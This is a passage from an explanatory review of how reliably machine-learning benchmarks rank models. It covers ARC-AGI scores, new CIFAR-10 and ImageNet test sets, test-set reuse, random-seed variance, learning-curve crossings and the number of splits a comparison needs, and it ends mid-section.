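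Ren and Liu concluded that HRM was closer to guessing than reasoning, so they improved the quality and number of its guesses without changing its architecture.

| Method | Sudoku accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0 |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9 |
| Voting over 10 checkpoints from one training run | 64.2 |
| Voting over versions with relabelled digits | 73.2 |
| All three | 96.9 |

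The combined gain of 41.9 points is larger than TRM's 32.4-point lead over the original HRM. This gain puts HRM ahead of TRM's published Sudoku score, though that score came without the same changes. A fair ranking of the two architectures would need to use the same training data and number of attempts for both.

Voting also matters for TRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined one released set of weights, which scored 40.0% with voting over 1,000 transformed versions of each task and 29.25% with a single attempt. Replacing each task's code with a blank or random one reduced the score to zero. This follows from the design, because without the right code the network has no information about which rule to apply.

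With voting, TRM reached 38.25% after its first recursion step, and further steps added only about two points. Wang and colleagues similarly found that extra passes at test time hardly helped HRM on ARC, though they did help on Sudoku, so the gain from running a recursive model longer depends on the puzzle.

A more ordinary design can also match these scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that generates its answer one piece at a time and was trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. Like HRM and TRM, it learned from the test tasks' demonstration pairs and used a learned code for each task. It scored 44% on the public tasks, where the margin of error is about five points, so this result doesn't show whether it is better or worse than either model.

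### Where ARC-AGI scores stand

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams have since passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, in the contest whose results came out on 4 December 2026. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner and 2% for HRM on the hidden tasks it was tested on in 2025.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments whose rules and goals the system must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard test setup. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, so even on a hidden test set, scores are comparable only if the setup is the same.

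## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: new test sets, test-set reuse and random seeds

ARC Prize's 100 hidden tasks were too few to show whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's public score was inflated. The evidence is much better for image classification, because researchers have collected thousands of new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which the field had been reusing for almost ten years.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The standard split reserves 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 24 times as many training images, and its images are much larger. Most researchers use its validation set of 50,000 images as a test set.

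### Collecting the test sets again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new CIFAR-10 test set by repeating the original procedure (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). They then did the same for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images found by entering keywords into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword, such as "stealth bomber", the most common one for aeroplanes. To keep the mix of subjects similar, they drew new images from the 25 most common keywords in each class, in the same proportions. One researcher chose images by following the original instructions to labellers, and another checked them. They removed near-duplicates and kept about 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about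 the same time as the originals. At least ten paid online workers judged each one, and the final set had 10,000 images.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every model lost accuracy on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Two straight lines describe the results well, with accuracies in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

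On CIFAR-10, a score of 93% on the original test set corresponds to about 84.5% on the new one, and 97% corresponds to about 91.2%. The better model's lead grows from four percentage points to almost seven.

The models' ranking changed little on the new test sets. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, ranked 64th on both the original and new test sets.

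The 2018 study lists old and new scores for 30 CIFAR-10 models. Among the 28 with the highest old scores, 23 of the 378 pairs changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.88. The models in each of those 23 pairs were at most 0.8 points apart on the old test set. The top five models all had old scores between 96.9% and 97.1%, and half of their pairs changed order, so their tau is zero.

### Harder images or too much reuse

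Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into three parts:

drop = inflation from reusing the old test set + effect of harder images + chance

Chance accounts for only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. To tell whether the rest came from test-set reuse or harder images, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If reuse were the cause, newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because they followed more years of tuning on the original test images. They lost the least, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

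The drop in percentage points isn't a fair measure, though, because a model with few errors has less accuracy to lose. The trend reverses when the drop is measured as a relative increase in error. The error rates of some of the best models tripled, while those of simpler models rose by factors of 1.7 to 2.3.

Recht and colleagues also propose a simple model that suggests a better scale. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and

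probability of a correct answer = Φ(skill − difficulty)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the new images are harder by a constant amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) should fall by the same amount for every classifier. The last column below applies this to their CIFAR-10 results.

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Drop in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) |
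|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (no deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |

On this scale, the weakest and strongest models lost the same amount, as we would expect if the new images were simply harder. On ImageNet, the best network lost slightly more (0.36) than AlexNet (0.31).

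CIFAR-10 is small and quick to train on, so researchers have probably tuned on it more heavily than on ImageNet. Yet Recht and colleagues found no more damage from test-set reuse on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated all scores about equally, but that would leave the ranking unchanged.

Small differences in how people select images can change scores a lot. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets that differed in how consistently online workers matched each image to its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third. Models' scores on the original test set still closely predicted their scores on all three.

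### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a researcher tests k models that all have the same true accuracy p. Each measured score is p plus some luck, and the standard deviation of that luck is the standard error from the first section. The researcher then reports the highest score, which probably belongs to one of the luckiest models. If the models make their mistakes independently, the average inflation for large k is roughly

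√(2 ln k) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of test items. The formula gives values that are too high for small k, so the table uses a more exact calculation. It shows the average inflation in percentage points when every model's true accuracy is 80%.

| Models tried | 500 test items | 2,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
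| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Trying a hundred times as many models only about doubles the inflation. Using four times as many test items halves it.

Reuse can do more damage when earlier scores guide the choice of later models. For example, someone could test many nearly random classifiers, keep those that happened to score well and combine their votes. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), this strategy can produce an error that grows like √(k/n) instead of √((ln k)/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test items. Ignoring constant factors, 100 models and 10,000 items would give an error of 10 points instead of 2. This is also why *The Ladder* (2015) warns that public leaderboard scores can become biased.

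Real models are less of a threat because they tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When models share their mistakes, a lucky set of test items raises all their scores together, so the best one gains less from being selected. If all the models are equally accurate and equally similar, this multiplies the inflation by

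√(d / (2p(1 − p)))

where d is the share of items that only one model of a pair gets right. With d at 0.15 and the average ImageNet accuracy of 75.6%, the factor is 0.64, so similarity removes about a third of the inflation.

The size of the test set matters more than the similarity between models. Mania and colleagues calculate that, without counting similarity, researchers could test 257,397 models chosen in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 images and have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Counting similarity raises the number of models about fourfold.

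### Evidence from Kaggle

A new test set can be harder or easier than the old one. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, mostly avoids this problem by randomly splitting each test set into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part for choosing the winner, much as Netflix did.

Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 of these competitions, looking most closely at 34 scored by accuracy. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, they found little sign of harm from test-set reuse. In 29 of the 34, average public and private accuracy differed by at most about two points, with differences in both directions. Among the top tenth of submissions, any inflation was typically below one point.

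One of the five exceptions did not split its test data at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public test set of 90 items, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209 items. Chance alone can produce large gaps on sets that small, so even these cases don't clearly show damage from reuse. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum test set size to protect against such damage.

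Many of the benchmarks in the earlier sections are far smaller than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. By 2024, developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

The Kaggle study compared scores, not ranks. When many entries have nearly equal scores, small random changes can move them many places even if reusing the test set has done no damage. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though the gap between them is large in some competitions.

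### What a training seed can change

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The seed determined the initial weights, the data order and other random steps in training. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same design would differ by more than half a point about one time in eight. Picard notes that computer vision researchers would widely consider a 1.82-point gap, the full range, significant.

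Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The seeds changed only the last layer's initial weights and the order of the data, but each network's scores spanned about half a percentage point. The worst run of a vision transformer (76.63%) beat the best run of a convolutional network pretrained in a similar way (75.35%), so no choice among these seeds would have reversed their order. Two versions of the convolutional network with different pretraining were only 0.33 points apart on average, and their ranges overlapped.

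Candidates in automated architecture search can have even closer scores. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, trained 214 random architectures from a widely used search space on CIFAR-10. All scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. They then trained 32 architectures twice, with different seeds. The average score changed by 0.13 points and no score changed by more than 0.39, but Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, so about a quarter of the pairs of architectures changed order.

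This result is compatible with the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found, because rankings agree more when the differences in accuracy between models are larger relative to the noise. If seed noise and differences between designs are both normally distributed, the figures from Yang and colleagues imply a tau of about 0.55, close to what they observed. If the noise were the same but the designs' true accuracies had a standard deviation of one point, tau would be about 0.90.

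Yang and colleagues also changed the number of repeated blocks in another 32 networks and got a tau of 0.54 between the two rankings. They took this as evidence that depth affects the ranking. But changing only the seed had reduced agreement at least as much, so this comparison doesn't show a separate effect of depth.

The training recipe mattered much more than the choice among these architectures. The most elaborate procedure was more than three points more accurate than the simplest, although some of its changes, such as wider layers, altered the architecture itself. The best search method improved on random architectures by only 0.69 points on CIFAR-10.

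### Why a lucky run may be no better

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2024) disagrees in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (earlier titled *Calibrated Chaos*), whose main claim is that most variation between fully trained networks comes from luck on the particular test items.

Jordan trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the training seed, and scored every run on each half of the test set. If some seeds produced better networks, the best runs on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

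The explanation is that a network's successes on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. Over all possible images, such random successes and failures would nearly cancel out, but over 10,000 images they don't fully. Jordan estimates the real variation in quality as

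true variance ≈ variance of test accuracy − variance expected from independent errors

The standard deviation was 0.15 points on the test set but only about 0.03 in true accuracy.

"Calibrated" here means, for example, that among the images that 30% to 40% of networks call cats, about 30% to 40% are cats. The networks must therefore disagree about many of these images, which makes their scores vary on any finite test set. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives an estimate of that variance, the average error rate divided by twice the number of test images.

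This variation can reverse a ranking even though it may not matter to someone using the network. If one architecture is truly 0.1 points better than another and each score has a standard deviation of 0.15, comparing one run of each will give the wrong order about a third of the time. Rerunning training and keeping the best score would not produce a better network.

The argument doesn't apply to all training. After only four passes through the data, most of the variation in Jordan's experiment reflected real differences in quality. The same was true of fine-tuning BERT-large on a small dataset, where the standard deviation was 2.24 points in test-set accuracy and an estimated 2.08 points in true accuracy. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.

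### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 also has some overlap between its training and test sets. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, inspected the most similar pairs of images and found that about 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates in the training set. The figure was 10% for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Most duplicates were the same photograph with a change such as a shift in colour or position. A ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set.

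Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images and tested six architectures. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The architectures' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the only change was that Wide ResNet and DenseNet, whose original error rates were 3.89% and 3.90%, swapped places.

Removing duplicates from Squirrel and Chameleon changed the ranking of graph networks much more. All six image networks could memorise their training data, so they probably benefited similarly from the overlap. Barz and Denzler warn that a smaller design that generalised just as well but memorised less might have looked worse than it was and gone unpublished.

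### Rankings under natural shifts

The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets differ from the originals only by accident. Larger shifts in the data are a more severe test of whether a ranking holds. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reviews evidence that small changes to the data can sharply lower ImageNet scores while leaving the ranking largely unchanged.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) tests whether difficult backgrounds change the order of image classifiers. On a new set of images, accuracy on the hardest pairing correlated at 0.928 with ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.873 over all the combinations tested. None of the 206 pairs of classifiers in which one had a reliable lead met the study's criterion for a reversal. Five pairs did change order by more than 0.02 in estimated accuracy, and for two of them the uncertainty interval excluded a tie.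 Among so many pairs, a few such cases could arise by chance.

Architecture rankings that are stable under shifts in image data may not be stable under shifts in other kinds of data. In the 2026 study of drug binding described above, one architecture came first on three shifted test sets and last on a fourth.

The training seed also affects a network's true accuracy more on shifted data than on matched data. Jordan trained 1,000 identical networks on ImageNet with different seeds. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.07 on the images that Recht and colleagues collected. It was between 0.18 and 0.26 on three deliberately shifted datasets, including one of sketches.

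## Smaller training sets and other benchmarks: when rankings carry over

Researchers used the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets to evaluate networks that were already trained. But people who choose an architecture on a small benchmark often need to know whether it will still be the best choice when they train it on more data or for another task.

### How learning curves cross

A learning curve plots a learning procedure's average error against the number of training items. In the notation of the first section, it shows how R(F, n) changes with n. According to Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a power law with a floor often fits such curves well:

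error = c + a × n^(−b)

Here c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b sets how quickly the error falls, and a sets how far above the floor the curve starts. Take two invented architectures with these errors in percent:

A: 10 + 100/√n

B: 5 + 300/√n

| Training items | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| 1,600 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 8.0 |

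The curves cross at 1,600 items. A benchmark with 1,000 training items would rank A first, which is correct at that size but wrong at 10,000. More seeds and splits would only make the researcher more confident in A.

Two curves with the same b and c never cross, whatever their values of a. Such pairs may be common in deep learning. Viering and Loog describe a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues in which b depended mostly on the field, such as translation or speech recognition, while the architecture and optimiser mainly affected a. They caution that the study did not try other formulas, and that the pattern appeared only when the researchers retuned hyperparameters and network size for each amount of data.

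Learning-curve crossings are well documented for simpler methods. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with little data but worse with more. In another comparison, the curves for logistic regression and naive Bayes crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Some of the other curves might have crossed on larger datasets.

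*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 265 datasets, mostly from classical methods with default settings. Yan, Mohr and Viering tested how crossing curves affect successive halving, which trains all candidates on a little data, drops the worst and repeats with more data. It almost always chose the best or second best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often with five whose curves often crossed.

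The training recipe can distort a curve. The error of the one standard neural network in the database peaked at certain training set sizes because the last batch in each pass contained only one or a few items. Rescaling the input features to a common mean and spread removed the peaks.

### Image networks trained on a few examples per class

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, checked whether the ranking of image networks changes with the size of the training set. They trained each architecture on random subsets of four datasets, from a few images per class up to the full training set, and always scored it on the same held-out images.

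| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Architectures | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | Fully connected networks with and without dropout, a convolutional network | 30 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 112,800 | 47 | The same | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | Fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNet-20, Wide ResNets, five designs from a search space | 30 |
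| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | VGG-16, Inception, several ResNets, a network with attention | 5 |

They found no pair of architectures whose curves crossed by more than the standard deviation between seeds. They therefore hypothesized that two sufficiently large, well-tuned networks rank in the same order at every training size, provided the data come from the same source. They knew of no theoretical argument for this.

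Three features of the experiment may help explain the result, and network size is probably the most important. Bornschein and colleagues counted a network as large enough if doubling its number of weights didn't noticeably improve it. They found that small training sets did not require small networks. Even with about 2.3 ImageNet images per class, a ResNet-101 with 16 times the usual number of weights did no worse than the standard one. This removes the usual reason for rankings to reverse as the training set grows, which is that a small model does better at first and then runs out of capacity. They left logistic regression out of the hypothesis because it can't be enlarged in this way.

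They also chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and training size. They trained networks on small subsets for as many weight updates as on the full dataset, so no network did badly on a subset just because training ended early.

The third feature is calibration. Bornschein and colleagues ranked the networks by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a network gives to the correct class. A network trained on few images tends to become overconfident, and a few confident mistakes can dominate its score. The researchers corrected this by dividing the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, which they fitted on held-back images (usually a tenth of the available data). For example, if a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.0001, its loss is 9.2. A temperature of 4 raises the probability to about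 0.09 and cuts the loss to 2.4, although the network still picks the wrong class. Calibration makes the curves smoother, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the conclusion also held for error rates, which temperature does not affect.

The evidence that rankings carry over is good for large performance differences between image networks and weaker for small differences. On CIFAR-10 the architectures performed more similarly and the uncertainty was greater, so small crossings between their curves could have gone unnoticed. The five designs from the search space were deliberately chosen to differ in performance, whereas an architecture search has to choose between designs that perform almost equally. The attention network was included as a possible exception, but its curve mostly followed that of the ResNet layers inside it.

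A smaller training set can even make a ranking clearer. With very few images, all networks are close to guessing, and with very many they should approach the same minimum error, so the gaps between them are widest in between. To account for noise, Bornschein and colleagues divided the gap between two networks by its standard deviation. On ImageNet, this ratio was good with 128,000 images, a tenth of the full set, and ResNets trained on that many could stop after a seventh to a quarter of the usual updates.

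### Winners that change with the amount of data

Rankings carried over less well in an engineering benchmark. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) compared 66 models that generate shapes or predict physical quantities such as stress and air pressure. A single simulation can take a lot of computation, so most of the training sets had only 20, 50, 100 or 200 samples. The top model changed with the size of the training set in six of the seven tasks.

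This does not refute the hypothesis about image networks. Lee and colleagues used each model's published hyperparameters at every training size and did not enlarge the networks to the point where size stopped mattering. Some of the models were not neural networks, and nearly equal models can swap ranks by chance. But many engineers similarly take a published model and train it on the few simulations they can run. For them, a ranking at 200 samples is a poor guide to the best choice at 20. In word inflection, rankings also differed between 400 and 1,600 training items in every language.

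Two kinds of language model also appear to switch rank. Ordinary autoregressive models predict the next word, while masked diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden words. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that when training repeats a limited text many times, autoregressive models lead at first, then overfit and fall behind. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), every model had a billion weights and trained on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when there was little unique text. When there was more, they did so later or not at all during training.

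Masked diffusion's advantage may come from the training recipe. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to token dropout, the random removal of words from the input, which is built into masked diffusion. Autoregressive models trained with dropout and weight decay used limited data as well or better. As with the recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank, better regularisation could remove a difference that looked fundamental.

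### Twenty approaches on 32 question-answering benchmarks

A ranking can also fail to carry over because the new task is different. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* for systems that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. They used 20 approaches published between 2016 and 2020, each combining an architecture with a training procedure. They trained and tested every approach separately on each of 32 benchmarks, always with training and test data from the same benchmark.

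They call the agreement between two benchmarks concurrence:

concurrence = correlation, over all approaches, between scores on benchmark 1 and scores on benchmark 2

As a rough guide, they treat a Kendall's tau above 0.8 as high. The table gives tau with three benchmarks of human-written questions: SQuAD (about Wikipedia passages), NewsQA (about news articles) and Natural Questions (from web searches).

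| Benchmark | Type | SQuAD | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Written by people | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | Written by people, needs several steps | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| DROP | Written by people, needs arithmetic | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Children's Book Test (two versions) | Fill in the blank | 0.85, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.78, 0.79 |
| LAMBADA | Fill in the blank | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
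| CNN | Fill in the blank | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in the blank | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| SQuAD with 20,000 training questions | Subset | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD with 10,000 | Subset | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD with 1,000 | Subset | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Tau averaged 0.84 over all 15 pairs of the six human-written benchmarks. Cutting SQuAD's training set from 88,000 questions to 20,000 barely changed the ranking, and even 10,000 questions preserved most of it. The test set stayed at roughly 10,000 questions, so these results are not evidence that a small test set would be enough.

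Pretraining accounts for much of the agreement. Ten of the approaches used pretrained language models and ten did not, and on SQuAD every pretrained approach beat every non-pretrained one by at least eight points. Of the 190 pairs of approaches, 100 contain one of each kind. If pretraining always won and the order within each group were random, tau would still average 100/190, or 0.53. A tau of 0.84 then implies a tau of about 0.66 among pairs of the same kind. That is still substantial agreement, but the rankings are less reliable for choosing between two similar architectures than the overall tau suggests.

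Two of the fill-in-the-blank benchmarks, CNN and ReCoRD, agreed less well with SQuAD. On CNN, the outliers were two versions of one approach, whose text processing may have been tailored to SQuAD. ReCoRD excludes every question that a strong system without pretraining answered correctly. Approaches weaker than that system were therefore tested only on questions it had got wrong, and their ranking did not match SQuAD's.

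The clearest failure was bAbI, a set of simple tasks about a simulated world, which didn't separate the approaches at either training set size. With 900 training examples per task, most approaches were either nearly perfect or close to guessing. With 9,000, they were nearly perfect on almost every task.

Liu and colleagues then built artificial benchmarks to find out what makes a benchmark agree with SQuAD. In the first, each passage was a string of random words, and the question was a garbled copy of the words around the answer. It ranked the non-pretrained approaches much as SQuAD did, apparently because they rely heavily on matching similar words on SQuAD. Pretraining gave no advantage on this benchmark, so the overall agreement was low. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia text did not help, and tau among the pretrained approaches was −0.19. A second benchmark, built from facts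 in the Wikidata database, also required knowing, for example, that NASA is a space agency or that "employer" is the reverse of "employee". It agreed well with SQuAD for both kinds of approach although its passages were not normal English, so realistic text was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement.

The study used the settings chosen for SQuAD and five random alternatives, rather than tuning every approach for every benchmark. All 20 approaches had been tested on SQuAD when they were first published, so the study probably left out designs that failed there but might have done well elsewhere.

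### Giving pretrained models the same preparation

Current language models often rank differently from one benchmark to another, partly because their developers trained them on different text, some of it much closer to a particular test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026; first released in 2025) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training data before testing it. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, using three learning rates for each pairing of model and benchmark.

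The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ordered differently fell from 24% to 12%. The average tau for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark that had looked like an outlier, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

This is strong evidence that unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence about architectures. The models had been pretrained on different data and ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights. A model's overall score after fine-tuning rose with the computation used to pretrain it, so part of the agreement is due to large models beating small ones everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the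 models. Agreement might have been lower with those included.

Self-pretraining on Long Range Arena was also meant to prepare the models equally, but they started from random weights, so the results are more direct evidence about architecture.

### When a small benchmark can stand in for a larger one

The small benchmark must test the abilities that distinguish the candidates on the larger one, and its scores must be well above chance and below the maximum. Shrinking the training set is safer than shrinking the test set. The candidates should also start with the same kind of pretraining they will have in use, as results on Long Range Arena showed.

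Each network should be large enough that more weights wouldn't help, and it should be retuned at each training size. Retuning matters most in the smallest experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with many random hyperparameter settings. With 4 million weights, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result. With 134 million weights and correspondingly more text, 28.1% did. At the small sizes, they needed about 256 settings per size to predict accurately how larger models would perform, and with 16 they could not see a reliable trend. Such a search is feasible because computation grows with the square of model size when the data grows in proportion. One run with a billion weights takes as much computation as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

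Lourie and colleagues applied this to the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The field had taken years to settle this question. The original design put the layers after each residual connection (post-norm), and later designs moved them before each attention or feed-forward block (pre-norm). In models with 4, 34 and 134 million weights, pre-norm improved more with size and was easier to tune, which matches what the field concluded from larger models.

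Their fitted curves also show why such a result may not hold far beyond the tested sizes. When each design had its own floor, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger size, but when the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The floor is hard to estimate from small models because most of their error lies above it. In the invented example, the floor makes up only 5 of architecture B's 35 points of error at 100 items, yet it determines which architecture eventually wins. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise comparing designs near the tested sizes and checking the prediction on at least one larger size not used to fit the curve.

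## How many splits, seeds and test items a ranking needs

Even a fair comparison at one training size can rank architectures in the wrong order if it uses too few training runs or too few test items. More runs average out the randomness in training and in splitting the data, but they can't fully make up for a small dataset. It therefore helps to know where the variation comes from before committing compute.

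### What makes a score vary

Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation one at a time. Their five tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of variation in training, they changed the seed 200 times and held everything else fixed. For each of several search methods, they also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches of up to 200 trials.

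Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights produced much less, about as much as changing the order of the training data or, on average, repeating the hyperparameter search. These variances don't simply add up, because the sources are not independent.

The average published improvement was about twice the standard deviation of a single score. If scores are normally distributed, two equally good designs would differ by at least that much in about 16% of single-run comparisons.

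### Why new seeds alone are not enough

Researchers often retrain a network on one fixed split, changing only the seeds for the initial weights and data order. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects that this covers only a small part of the range of performance an architecture can reach, because the learning rate, dropout and other settings stay the same. Of 85 language-processing papers that mentioned random seeds and neural networks, 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 compared performance by varying only the seed.

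To compare the best network each architecture can produce, Bethard instead recommends tuning every setting, including the seed, and then resampling the test items to estimate the uncertainty. To compare architectures more generally, Bethard recommends training each one with many randomly drawn settings and comparing the scores.

Both suggestions have drawbacks. Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment showed that tuning the seed can mostly select lucky runs. Seed selection makes more sense when some runs really fail, as in fine-tuning BERT-large. Drawing settings at random makes the result depend on the ranges the researcher chose. A design excellent at one learning rate and poor at most others would rank low if the range was wide.

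Bouthillier and colleagues treat the hyperparameter search as part of the procedure, so ideally they would repeat it for every split. Doing this 100 times took 1,070 hours, while running one search and reusing its settings for 100 runs took 21 hours. The runs that reuse settings are less informative because they all depend on the result of one search. The table shows how many fully independent runs, each with its own search, would estimate average performance as precisely as 100 runs that share a search.

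| What changes between the 100 runs | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | At most about 2 |
| Data split only | 2 to 10 |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100 |

The ranges cover the five tasks. There is little reason to vary only the weights, since varying everything takes no more computing time.

Comparing two networks on one fixed split can rank them in the wrong order. In *FIESTA*, Moss, Moore and colleagues (2019) trained two networks that find names in text, using five seeds on each of 150 random splits. One network was better overall, but on one of the splits they show, the other did better over the five runs.

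### The variance of an average over splits

Suppose a researcher trains and tests an architecture on K random splits and averages the scores. Let s² be the variance of one split's score and c the covariance between the scores from two splits, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and averaging divides the total by K²:

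variance of the average = (K·s² + K(K − 1)·c)/K² = s²/K + (K − 1)c/K

The first term shrinks towards zero as K grows, while the second approaches c. If the splits were independent, c would be zero and 20 splits would cut the variance to 5% of its value for a single split. But all the splits draw on the same dataset, so if it contains unusually easy items, every split tends to score too high.

A common approximation from Nadeau and Bengio sets c to s² times the fraction of items used for testing. Two splits that each test 20% of the items share, on average, a fifth of their test items. If an item's result did not depend on which items the network had trained on, the correlation between the two splits' scores would be exactly 0.2.

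| Splits | Variance, as a share of a single split's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 24% |
| Unlimited | 20% |

By this calculation, there is little point in going far beyond five splits.

### Sample gain

Eve and colleagues found that more splits often help much more than this. They measured the benefit as a sample gain:

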